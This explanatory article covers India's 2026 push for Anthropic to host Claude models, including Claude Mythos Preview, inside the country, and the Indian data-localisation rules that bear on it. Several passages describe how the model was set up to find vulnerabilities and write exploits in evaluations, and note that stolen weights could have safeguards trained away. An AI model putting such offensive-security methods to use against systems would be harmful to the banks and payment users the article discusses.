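# India's push to have advanced AI models such as Claude Mythos hosted inside the country

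## What local hosting means and why Mythos raised the question

In May 2026 the news site Moneycontrol reported that Indian officials were pressing Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, to host those models inside India if banks, telecom operators and other critical services were to use them. The officials made the request in talks with the company and did not publish a rule. One of Moneycontrol's unnamed sources said the meetings "were not about policy formulation", according to Business Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos triggers call for sovereign AI infrastructure in India* (2026).

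Local hosting, which officials and the press also call "sovereign hosting", means running a model on machines inside India, whoever owns them. News accounts often use the term more broadly. Free Press Journal, for instance, took the request to cover storing data, processing AI workloads and operating the infrastructure in India. A company can do one of these without the others, and much of the confusion about the Indian request comes from treating them as the same thing.

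### One request from a bank to a model and back

Suppose a customer of an Indian bank disputes a payment and a clerk asks an AI model to summarise the case. The bank stores the customer's records in a database in Mumbai. Keeping stored data in a given country is called data residency. The bank's software copies the relevant records, adds the clerk's question and sends the whole text, called a prompt, to an internet address that the model's vendor provides.

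The servers at that address may be anywhere. They decrypt the prompt, split it into short pieces of text called tokens, and run the model on them to produce an answer one token at a time, a computation called inference. They then send the answer back to Mumbai. The original records never left the database, but a readable copy went wherever the inference ran, and it stays there longer if the vendor keeps logs. Business Standard's *From data localisation to AI localisation* (2026) makes the same distinction, using the example of a company that stores customer records in an Indian data centre but uses an AI service whose servers are elsewhere.

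A model consists of weights, the numbers set during training that turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, even if its developer objects. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so the bank in the example buys answers and never has the model. This would remain true if the machines moved to Mumbai, because the vendor and its cloud partner would control the copy of the weights stored there.

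Any arrangement of this kind comes down to four questions:

1. Where is the data stored?
2. Where does inference run?
3. Who holds the weights?
4. Whose government can stop the service?

The answers can point to different countries. If the bank's records sit in Mumbai, the inference runs in the United States and only the American vendor holds the weights, India has little beyond the stored data. The Indian government can forbid the bank to use the service, but the US government can order the vendor to withdraw it. OpenAI's Indian customers were in roughly this position when the hosting request became public. The company had offered storage in India since May 2025, but inference still ran on servers overseas, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* (2026).

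Hosting a model in India does not necessarily protect users there from losing access to it. In June 2026 a US order barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. The company could not enforce the bar selectively, so it shut both down for everyone for almost three weeks, according to Lakshmi T (2026) in *Explained*. Servers in Mumbai would not have helped, because the order applied to the company and restricted access by nationality. A bank that runs an open-weight model in its own data centre is much harder to cut off in this way, though it may have to accept a weaker model.

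### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Officials had reasons to care about local hosting before 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview made it urgent. Anthropic announced the general-purpose model on 7 April 2026 and had not trained it specifically to break into software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account, attributes the model's skill at doing so to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. According to the paper, the same improvements make the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them.

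Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and instead gave it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that the people who maintain the world's most important software could find and fix its flaws before attackers had a model of similar strength. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access too. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

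Participants reached the model through Anthropic's interface or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so even those with the best access had only a hosted service. A bank in the programme, for example, sent its code to machines run by Anthropic or a cloud company and got findings back.

ThePrint's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026) reported that no Indian bank, government agency or technology company was in the programme at the start. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that a few Indian organisations had joined by June, though their names had not been disclosed.

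### What the model could do

An attack requires both finding a vulnerability (a flaw in a program that an attacker could use) and writing an exploit (the working code that uses the flaw). The evidence of Mythos's skill at writing exploits is much stronger than the evidence of its skill at finding vulnerabilities.

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model had first ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to hold interesting bugs. Many copies then worked in parallel, each on a different file, reading the code, guessing at a flaw and running the program to test the guess. A final copy reviewed each bug report and threw out the trivial ones.

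The method turned up a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000. The method also turned up a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had hit five million times. Anthropic emphasized this flaw, although its own researchers thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack. In total, the company reported thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

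The jump in exploit writing was steeper. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer academic test with 41 patched flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview gained the ability to run arbitrary code through 21 of them, and no other model did so even once under the same conditions.

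These are the company's own figures, but outside testers found much the same. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles that no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, though, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system, which a large bank's ought to be.

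*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is the most useful outside assessment. It combines about fifteen cyber security tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months ahead.

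Epoch AI was less sure about the model's advantage in finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities on record at 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also put a great deal of money into the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Results from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, support this possibility. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. That would still help security teams a lot, because checking reports takes most of the human time.

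Some of the numbers in the Indian press deserve less trust. Outlook Business wrote that Mythos took just seven weeks to find 2,000 vulnerabilities that human experts had missed for decades, and repeated the figure in a second article, *Mythos Hunts Vulnerabilities Faster Than Anyone Can Fix Them* (2026). Neither article gives a source, and the count does not appear in Anthropic's April announcement or its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). In the update, the figure 2,000 appears only as the number of bugs that one partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found in its own systems.

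Anthropic's own totals are larger but less certain. Its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by late May. In open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself, the model had flagged 23,019 candidates and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws, but only 62.4% as high or critical. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) adds that some 21,000 candidates had received no outside review, and that the ones people did check were unlikely to be a random sample. These figures support a claim of "thousands of real flaws", but any more exact count depends on who was counting and what they counted.

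### Why Indian officials were alarmed

Several Indian bodies took part in the response. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on AI policy and opened talks with Anthropic about access. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national cyber security agency, warned organisations on 26 April to treat every newly disclosed flaw as exploitable within hours. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, supervises banks and payment systems. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) regulates the securities markets. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which began as an initiative of RBI and the Indian Banks' Association, runs the country's instant payment system, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI).

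UPI is a major reason for the alarm. It handled 21.63 billion transactions in December 2025, or about 698 million a day, according to Vardhan's *UPI records highest ever monthly transactions at 21.63 Bn in December*. Outlook Business' *UPI Transactions Hit Record High Of ₹27.28 Lakh Crore In Oct* puts its share at 85% of all digital transactions in India. Few countries depend so heavily on one payment system, and The Week's *From Nirmala Sitharaman to Ashwini Vaishnaw, why India is running scared* (2026) describes a fear that UPI's success has left India more exposed.

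UPI also connects to many other systems. Kazim Rizvi, founder of the policy think tank The Dialogue, told ThePrint that a model like Mythos could find and combine mediocre flaws across Aadhaar, the national identity system, and the network through which Indians share financial data between institutions. It would not need one catastrophic flaw in Aadhaar, he said. Nobody has shown a model doing this to Indian systems, but Epoch AI notes that two Glasswing partners, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, saw Mythos Preview chain low-severity bugs into serious exploits.

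Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic's Mythos Despite Security Concerns* (2026) points out that old systems remain common in banking. Indian banks also put such weight on staying online that they cannot patch quickly, which is a particular weakness against a model whose clearest gain is in writing exploits. When a software maker publishes a fix, it also shows attackers where the flaw was, and Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn known but not yet widely patched flaws into working attacks. Project Glasswing therefore brought both benefits and risks to banks outside it. Indian users receive fixes to Linux or a web browser like everyone else, but attackers can often exploit the flaws before a slow bank installs the fixes. The project also did not scan the code that only Indian banks and NPCI run.

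On 23 April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, and the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, met bank leaders and regulators. Sitharaman called the threat "unprecedented" and said little was known about Mythos. The meeting was a precaution, and OECD's *Indian Government Urges Banks to Prepare for AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) records no incident. The concern continued into June, when RBI's financial stability report described AI-enabled attacks as "the most important near-term challenge" in cyber security, Outlook Business reported.

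These risks don't obviously explain the demand for local hosting. An attacker with a model this strong could probe UPI from anywhere, regardless of where Anthropic's servers were. An industry expert made the same point anonymously to ThePrint, saying that the target is traditional banking software and operating systems, and that vendors should keep attacking their own products and patch flaws as fast as Mythos finds them.

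Hosting matters once a bank wants to use such a model for its own defence. To have Mythos search its systems, the bank has to send its source code to the machines where the model runs, and the model returns a list of security flaws. Outlook Business reported that officials were already arguing that foreign-hosted AI in banking and telecoms carried jurisdictional, compliance and national security risks. They would probably be especially concerned about a list of a bank's unpatched flaws being on a server outside Indian jurisdiction.

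## The May 2026 request that Anthropic host its models in India

Nearly everything publicly known about the request comes from one Moneycontrol report, published around 8 May 2026, that relied on unnamed sources. Other outlets' summaries of the report agree on who met whom but differ on how firm the demand was and which sectors it covered.

### The meetings and the demand

Business Today reported that Anthropic's India team held virtual meetings with officials from the Finance Ministry, MeitY and CERT-In. They discussed access to Mythos, the threat it might pose and Anthropic's security and safety capabilities. One government official called the meetings "exploratory interactions" about how mature the model was, how large the threat was and what safeguards were needed. A source said the meetings were not about policy and that the government had first wanted to find out whether Mythos was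 a real technological leap or an overstated one. That was a fair question in early May, when most of the published figures still came from Anthropic.

The condition about hosting came from another unnamed person, who said, in Business Today's retelling, that government bodies and the financial sector could use advanced AI models safely only if the systems ran in India or on a secure, government-approved cloud platform. Business Today does not say whether the person worked for the government, but Outlook Business attributes much the same position to officials, who argued that AI systems in sensitive sectors could not run on foreign-hosted infrastructure.

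According to Ease My Prep's *Govt in Talks with Anthropic Over AI Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, told a conference in Chennai on 28 April that the government was speaking to Anthropic about Mythos and that AI-driven cyber attacks were a "very real threat". He publicly confirmed talks about cyber security, but the evidence for the hosting request still comes from Moneycontrol's anonymous sources.

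Accounts differ on which sectors must use locally hosted models. Outlook Business lists banking, telecoms and critical infrastructure. Business Today gives the same list in one place, and government operations and finance in another. Free Press Journal mentions governance, finance, healthcare and defence, but only as areas where AI use is growing. It also reports that India was encouraging AI companies in general to host their models locally, and that officials were considering whether foreign companies should work with Indian firms or cloud providers to do so. These details may well be right, but they deserve some caution because Free Press Journal also wrongly describes Mythos as a specialised model for enterprise applications.

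It is also unclear which models the officials meant. Outlook Business refers to Claude models generally, while Free Press Journal ties the discussions to Mythos. Any Indian company could already buy access to ordinary Claude models, and running those in India mainly required finding the machines. But hosting Mythos there would have meant sending a copy of Anthropic's most closely guarded model to a country where no organisation yet had permission to use it.

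Anthropic had given no assurance that it would host anything in India, according to Outlook Business. India was also talking to the US government about joining Project Glasswing. The two aims were in tension because Glasswing participants used Mythos on machines run by Anthropic or an American cloud company. A strict ban on foreign-hosted AI in banking would have kept Indian banks from using the service their government was seeking for them.

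### No published rule

India appears to have published no order, notification or official statement requiring companies to host AI models in the country. On 16 June, more than five weeks after the Moneycontrol story, TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026) still listed procurement rules for sensitive workloads among the gaps in Indian policy. India does not regulate AI as a standalone technology, according to India Briefing's *Deepfake, Content Labeling & Safe Harbor Risks for Global Platforms*. India's February 2026 changes to its internet rules cover deepfakes, other synthetic content and how quickly platforms must take down unlawful material.

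Neither article surveys all Indian regulation, and a ministry could have written privately to particular banks or telecom operators. A general rule would be much harder to miss, since every firm bound by it would have to know about it.

The wording of the news coverage could lead a reader to mistake the request for a rule. Business Today wrote that the government was "asking" Anthropic to host its models locally. Outlook Business wrote that it was "pushing for" this, and that AI systems in sensitive sectors "cannot operate" on foreign-hosted infrastructure. The last phrase reports what officials argued, but out of context it looks like a legal prohibition. Free Press Journal wrote of companies complying with India's "digital sovereignty goals", which also makes a policy aim look like a legal duty.

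Business Today almost certainly misprinted "now" as "not" when it wrote that the government is "not planning" to strengthen local control over powerful AI systems in crucial sectors, since the rest of the article is about a government seeking more control. Even with the correction, the sentence describes only a plan to strengthen that control.

India issued or discussed several real instruments around the same time, which may have added to the confusion. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* records that, three days before the Moneycontrol story, SEBI published an advisory that named Claude Mythos, but it was about how firms should prepare for AI tools that find vulnerabilities.

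In March the government had also issued guidelines on where its own databases and applications may be hosted. Vision IAS's *Desi data to get top secret & A-B sovereign cover* (2026) summarises them. Departments may not put secret or top secret data on any cloud. Category A data, which includes Aadhaar, UPI, voter and tax data, must stay on government cloud services or on "sovereign" clouds that MeitY has named. The summary does not mention AI models, but a department that pasted Category A records into a prompt for a model hosted abroad would presumably still break the guidelines, because the prompt would copy the data to a foreign cloud.

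The closest thing to a hosting rule for private companies was a proposal to require those in energy, telecoms and banking to use sovereign clouds. The government was considering it in late April, as Barik reported in *Govt keen firms in critical sectors use ‘Made in India’ cloud systems*. Banks mostly use AI models as cloud services, so such a mandate could cover Claude without naming it. But in mid-September the government was still working on its sovereign cloud and consulting Amazon, Google and Apple about it, according to Cobrapost's *India Works On "Sovereign Cloud", Consults Tech Giants Amazon, Google, Apple* (2026).

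### What a government-approved cloud could mean

Moneycontrol's source would have accepted hosting "within Indian borders" or on an approved cloud. The second option may also require hosting in India. MeitY keeps a list of cloud providers that it has assessed and cleared to serve government departments, and IBM, which sells such services, says they must be hosted in India.

A listed provider need not be Indian-owned, though. The list had 30 providers in September 2026, according to IANS's *India's cloud data capacity projected to grow nearly 4-5 times by 2030* (2026). They include Indian companies such as Jio and Tata Consultancy Services, and the Indian subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. If the source meant this list, Anthropic could meet the condition by running Claude in an Amazon data centre in Mumbai.

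The cloud proposal that Barik described had the more demanding aim of stopping foreign providers from unilaterally cutting off Indian companies. An American company's data centre in Mumbai would not prevent that. The table gives the answers to the four questions under each arrangement for a bank that uses Claude.

| | Claude on servers abroad | Claude on an American company's cloud in India | Claude on an Indian company's cloud |
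|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the data stored? | Records in India, copies of prompts abroad | India, if logs and backups stay there too | India, if logs and backups stay there too |
| Where does inference run? | Abroad | India | India |
| Who holds the weights? | Anthropic and its cloud partner | Anthropic and the American cloud company | Anthropic, with a copy on the Indian company's machines |
| Whose government can stop the service? | The US, by an order to the vendor; India, by forbidding banks to use it | The US, through either company; India, through the data centre or the bank | India, through the cloud company or the bank; the US, through Anthropic |

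The arrangement in the last column would give India the most control, and Anthropic has the most reason to refuse it. If the weights were on an Indian company's machines and the company could run them alone, the Indian government could in principle order it to keep running the model after Anthropic withdrew permission. Anthropic could prevent this by encrypting the weights and keeping the keys, but then Anthropic, and the US government through it, could still switch the model off. So who controls the service under a partnership with an Indian cloud provider depends in large part on technical terms that none of the press accounts describes.

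### Jurisdiction and compliance

Free Press Journal lists better oversight as one of the government's reasons for wanting local hosting. When inference runs in the United States, Indian investigators who want to enter the data centre, copy the logs or question the staff have to ask the company or go through the American authorities. With the machines in India, they can deal with the operator directly under Indian law. This is a real but limited benefit. An inspector could check who had access to the servers and where the logs went, but would learn little about why the model gave a particular answer.

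Local hosting does not end American jurisdiction either. Rajgopal, a cloud executive, makes this argument in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India’s Digital Future Hinges on Getting the Cloud Strategy Right*, noting that American cloud providers fall under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which could oblige them to share data. Rajgopal's company sells sovereign cloud services in India and so gains from this worry, but the legal point is sound. Another US law, the CLOUD Act of 2018, covers data that an American provider controls even if it is stored abroad. If a bank moved from Claude in Virginia to Claude on Amazon's machines in Mumbai, India would gain power over the bank's data, but the United States would keep most of its existing power over it.

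The case for local hosting is stronger where Indian rules already restrict the movement of data. The RBI has required payment companies to store payment data in India since 2018. Telecom operators may face a broader restriction. An industry executive quoted in Outlook Business' *Govt bars communication infra providers from sharing data outside India* described a framework under which network systems, data and logs must stay in India and nobody may route or share copies abroad. If that description is accurate, an operator could use a model hosted in India, but not one overseas, to check its network logs for signs of an intrusion.

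Running inference in India would not be enough to keep the data there. Vendors may store prompts to investigate misuse, copy logs to a backup site, or let support staff in another country look at a failed request. Any of these could send the data abroad, so a bank or telecom operator would need contract terms that cover all of them.

### Confidentiality

Concern about confidentiality is greatest when a bank asks a model to look for flaws in the bank's software, because anyone with access to the server or its logs can read the code and the model's findings.

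Moving the server to India reduces the number of foreign staff and agencies that can access that information. It does little to stop hackers, who can break into a badly run data centre in Mumbai as easily as one in Oregon. The operator's security probably matters more against hacking than the server's location.

Companies can also protect data by sending less of it. In Entrepreneur India's *Mythos is Coming to India*, Jaishiv Prakash, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, recommends that companies keep customer records in private systems and give the model only what it needs. They can mask names and account numbers or replace them with stand-ins. This would work well for the clerk summarising a disputed payment, since the model doesn't need to know who the customer is, but badly for a security review, because the flaw may be in the code the bank would rather hide. Prakash also notes that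 regulated firms have started running open-weight models on their own premises, so neither the code nor the findings need to leave the building.

### Cut-offs by a foreign company or government

Part of the officials' national security argument is that India could lose a service it has come to depend on. In 2025, for example, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Barik directly links the discussions of a sovereign cloud mandate to this incident. Microsoft blamed an automated compliance system and has since added a review by senior leaders.

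The Nayara case weakens the simplest argument for local hosting. Microsoft could suspend the service because it ran the service, and it would still have had that power if the machines had been in India. The case also shows that a government other than the vendor's own can cause a cut-off, since an American company stopped serving an Indian one because of a European decision.

The US government may gain another way to restrict what Indian customers use on American machines. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which, according to TechRepublic, would extend export controls to remote access over the internet or through cloud services if it became law.

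Local hosting helps with some interruptions. A damaged undersea cable or a failure in an American data centre would not stop a bank in Mumbai from using a model hosted in Mumbai. But the officials were also worried about political risks, and a bank would need a model it could run without the vendor's consent to protect itself against those.

### Attacks from outside India

Hosting a model in India affects only the information that Indian organisations send to it, not what an attacker abroad does with it. The risk that someone will use Mythos to attack Indian banks therefore doesn't justify hosting it in India, although news accounts often present the request as a response to that fear. Outlook Business, for instance, describes how exposed UPI and the banking system are and concludes that this makes "sovereign data hosting" more important.

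India could monitor servers inside the country for abuse, which might catch a careless attacker. The gain would be small, because a foreign attacker has little reason to choose the only servers that Indian authorities can inspect.

A strict hosting condition could make this danger worse. If India had forbidden banks to use models hosted abroad and Anthropic had declined to host Mythos locally, the banks would have lost a defensive tool without hindering attackers. Supporters of the condition could argue that sending a list of unpatched flaws abroad creates a new risk, and it does, but an attacker with a strong enough model can find the flaws without the list.

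The useful responses to outside attacks did not involve hosting models in India. The telecom department asked operators to assess the risk and their readiness, according to Business Today. The finance minister had already told the Indian Banks' Association to strengthen its defences, and the government set up a panel under the association's head, Challa Srinivasulu Setty, to plan countermeasures. By late May, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were using a secure environment to test how vulnerable their software was to Mythos, officials told Bloomberg in *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). Infosys was also preparing patches for Finacle, its widely used banking software. Such patches make Finacle safer against attackers anywhere, no matter where a bank runs its AI models.

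### The costs of hosting locally

Each additional site that holds a model's weights is another place they could be stolen from. A thief could use the model without the vendor's monitoring and train away its safeguards. Theft of an ordinary Claude model would mainly be a commercial loss, but theft of Mythos would defeat the purpose of restricting access to it. The thief could use it to attack targets that include India's own banks.

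The added risk depends on who runs the site. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already offered Mythos Preview to Glasswing participants, so using another of their data centres would add a copy of the model under controls that Anthropic knew. An Indian provider new to this work would have to build the controls and train the staff, and Anthropic would have to trust both. This is another reason the arrangement India would probably like best is the hardest to get.

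Indian clouds are also less capable. According to Barik, officials acknowledged that domestic services lacked the technical maturity and scale of their international competitors. A bank forced to move early might get a less reliable system in exchange for more national control. Rajgopal argues that the big international providers are expensive and that Indian ones can offer better value. Domestic providers might also mature faster with guaranteed customers, but the banks would be paying for weaker services in the meantime.

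Hardware is a more basic constraint. TechRepublic calls it the hardest gap in India's plans, because the most advanced facilities still depend on chips and networking equipment from global suppliers. India had 1.57 gigawatts of data centre capacity in August 2026 and expects nearly 8 gigawatts by 2030, according to IANS. Those figures include ordinary computing, so they are a poor measure of the capacity available for large AI models.

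Splitting a service by country wastes some capacity too. A vendor that can send requests anywhere can use idle machines in one region when another is busy. If Indian prompts must stay in India, the vendor has to keep enough machines there for the busiest hour and leave some of them idle at night. As a result, customers may face higher prices, longer waits and later access to new models.

Anthropic eventually accepted such costs for ordinary Claude models and began running some of them on Amazon's servers in India. Free Press Journal's *Claude Gets A Local Home In India* lists Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as the supported models, but not Mythos.

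## Existing Indian rules on where data may be kept and processed

Indian regulators were pushing firms to keep data on servers inside the country long before officials asked Anthropic to host a model there. They wrote their rules for databases, cloud services and outsourcing contracts, mostly before banks had much use for language models. Each rule binds particular firms or covers particular data, so whether a firm may use a model hosted abroad depends on who the firm is, what it puts in the prompt and, in some cases, how a single phrase is interpreted.

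### RBI's 2018 direction on payment data

The rule that matters most to banks is RBI's *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018), a direction that legally binds the firms it addresses. It requires everyone who runs a payment system in India to store all the data relating to it "in a system only in India". This includes the full details of each transaction and the information carried in the payment message. If part of a transaction takes place abroad, the operator may also store the data on that part abroad.

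The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) had noticed that some operators stored payment data outside India. It wanted "unfettered supervisory access" to that data, including copies held by vendors, and gave operators six months to comply with its rule that the data be stored in India. In 2021 it enforced the rule by barring American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking on new Indian card customers. It lifted the last of those bans in August 2022.

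In June 2019, the RBI responded to operators' repeated questions about the rule by publishing a set of answers, also titled *Storage of Payment System Data*. The answers define payment data broadly, including the customer's name, phone number and Aadhaar number, account details, passwords and PINs, and the time, amount and reference number of the transaction. The rule covers every bank operating in India, since all of them take part in payment systems. It also covers transactions that pass through vendors hired to provide payment services, and the licensed operator must make sure those vendors comply.

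RBI allows operators to process payments abroad, but they must bring the data back to India and delete the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours of processing, whichever is earlier. Operators asked whether they could keep data abroad until the period for customer disputes ended. RBI refused and told them to fetch the data from India whenever a dispute required it.

These answers are hard to apply to a language model. Suppose the bank clerk from the earlier example sends the record of a disputed payment to a model in the United States. RBI lets firms fetch stored data to handle disputes, so the bank could argue that the model may read the record as long as the vendor deletes it within a day. But RBI counts the day from when the payment is processed, and a customer may dispute it weeks later, so a strict reader would conclude that no copy may leave India at all. The vendor might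 reply that a prompt held in memory for a few seconds was never stored. On any of these readings, a vendor that logs prompts for a month would put the bank in breach.

The RBI seems to favour a strict approach to AI. NDTV's *RBI In Talks With Banks To Assess Risks Posed By Anthropic's Mythos*, a Reuters story from April 2026, cites unnamed sources who expected it to insist that all analytics on Indian customers' data follow its localisation rule. The RBI was also preparing guidelines for banks that partner with AI companies, including for Mythos and Claude, though the discussions were at an early stage. Another source said Mythos ran on tightly controlled servers in the United States, which could make tests on Indian data difficult.

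What the sources described would go well beyond the RBI's 2018 direction, which covers payment data, because "all analytics" would also include loan files and savings accounts. It might still not require local hosting. The direction lets firms process payments abroad for a few hours, so if the RBI wants the model itself to run in India, it will have to write a rule that requires this.

### RBI's rules on outsourcing

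RBI's outsourcing rules for banks deal mainly with the vendor. The *Reserve Bank of India (Commercial Banks – Managing Risks in Outsourcing) Directions* (2025) came into force on 28 November 2025 and replaced earlier instructions. Banks had to bring existing IT contracts into line by 10 April 2026 at the latest. The rules cover cloud computing and other IT services if a failure could seriously disrupt the bank or a leak could seriously affect its customers. A bank that hires a vendor abroad must monitor political and legal conditions in the vendor's country, have a plan for ending the arrangement, and ensure that both it and RBI have the right to inspect the vendor.

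The contract must provide for data to be stored only in India "(as applicable)" under existing requirements. The words in brackets mean that the clause only passes on storage duties from other rules, chiefly the 2018 direction. A bank may therefore use a foreign-hosted model on data that no other rule requires it to keep in India.

Inspection may be the harder condition to meet. Under the same directions, the vendor must give the bank, its auditors and RBI "unrestricted and effective access" to the relevant data and premises, subject to security protocols. The bank may accept a recognised certificate in place of its own audit, but RBI keeps its right to inspect. An American company that guards a model as closely as Anthropic guards Mythos would probably resist such access, wherever the servers were. The directions also call for banks to keep control of their encryption keys when they use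 cloud services. This protects stored files but not prompts, because the machine running the model has to read them.

RBI's directions exempt software that a bank buys by subscription, off-the-shelf products with little customisation, and external security audits such as penetration tests. A bank might try to avoid the requirements by describing Claude as subscription software, or a Mythos search for flaws as an external audit. But the directions do cover cloud services, and RBI lists software delivered over the internet among them. It is unclear from the text which description fits a hosted AI model, so relying on an exemption would be risky for anything that touches customer records.

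Payment companies that are not banks, such as NPCI, the card networks and wallet issuers, follow separate rules. RBI's *Framework for Outsourcing of Payment and Settlement-related Activities by Payment System Operators* (2021) requires them to ensure that their vendors, in India or abroad, obey the storage direction. RBI's *Master Directions on Cyber Resilience and Digital Payment Security Controls* (2024) added that operators and their vendors must follow any legal requirements on where infrastructure is located and where data is processed and stored. Like the clause for banks, this relies on requirements set in other rules.

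On 5 November 2026 RBI merged the 2024 directions into a single rulebook, which took effect at once for large and medium operators and will bind small ones from April 2028. Business Standard's *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment system operators* (2026) reports that the rulebook repealed six older circulars. The change was smaller than that headline suggests, since Makhana Mornings' *RBI’s combined payment-security rules separate advice from audit* (2026) traces several of the main safeguards to the 2024 directions and to circulars from 2019 and 2020. Neither article mentions a new duty to host anything in India, or a change to the storage direction or the 2021 outsourcing framework, so the direction and the framework probably still apply.

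RBI also reorganised its instructions to banks and other lenders in July. According to its *Reserve Bank of India issues Consolidated Supervisory Directions* (2026), 64 directions replaced 628 circulars on an "as is" basis, and RBI set aside suggestions for substantive changes.

Two drafts from the same summer could matter more. Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) describes a proposal that banks be able to shut down any AI model immediately if it produces harmful or wrong outputs. A bank can do that to a model hosted abroad by cutting the connection, so the proposal gives no obvious reason to move the servers. ANI's *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026) reports a draft framework on how financial firms manage data, including what they share with third parties. RBI took comments on it until 17 August. If RBI writes a rule on where AI prompts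 may be kept or processed, the final framework would be a natural place for it.

### Securities firms, insurers and government departments

SEBI has come closest to a rule on where inference runs. Its cloud framework of March 2023 applies to stock exchanges, depositories, brokers, fund managers and other firms it supervises. When these firms use cloud services, their data, including logs and any other information about the firm, must be stored and processed in India. SEBI wanted to protect its powers to search firms and seize records. The framework makes an allowance for foreign investors' data, provided the firm keeps the originals accessible in India.

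SEBI's cloud framework covers both storage and processing, and firms may use only cloud providers that are on MeitY's approved list and have audited data centres. A broker that sent client records to a model in Virginia would have trouble complying even if the vendor deleted them immediately. SEBI added a wider localisation standard to its general cyber security framework in August 2024, but suspended it that December after firms raised concerns. The cloud framework does not depend on that standard.

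The insurance regulator, IRDAI, has a narrower rule, which governs storage but contains no general ban on processing abroad. Since 2015 it has required insurers to use data centres inside the country to store electronic records of policies issued and claims made in India, and the regulations that replaced the 2015 ones in 2025 keep the requirement. An insurer could store a claim file in Mumbai and use an American model to summarise it, but the vendor's log of the prompt might count as a copy of the record held overseas. IRDAI's separate outsourcing rules govern the contract with the vendor.

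MeitY's list of approved cloud providers restricts both the vendor and the location of the service, but it directly binds only government departments. MeitY approves particular services and data centres, so Amazon's presence on the list doesn't mean that every AI model it offers from Mumbai is approved. Stockbrokers must also use a listed provider. RBI doesn't require banks to do so, though it is a sensible choice that helps with the risk assessment.

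### The data protection law

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 applies across sectors and is much more permissive. Firms may transfer personal data to any country except those that the government restricts by notification. The Act treats sending data abroad for processing as a transfer, so it covers prompts containing personal data sent to an AI model hosted abroad, as well as backups stored there. It also leaves stricter laws in force, so banks must still follow the 2018 payment rule.

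The government completed the law in November 2025 with detailed Rules, two of which could become important for AI. One lets the government set conditions on making personal data available to a foreign state or its agencies. The government could use it to require safeguards against American demands for data held by a cloud company, though American law would still apply.

The other rule applies to "significant data fiduciaries", organisations that the government singles out because of the volume or sensitivity of the data they handle. After a committee makes recommendations, the government may specify kinds of personal data that these organisations must not transfer out of India. A large bank or telecom operator could well be in this group. If the government specified account records, for example, the bank could not send them to a model hosted abroad, even if they would be deleted within seconds.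 It could then use only models running in India to process those records, even though the rule would not mention AI.

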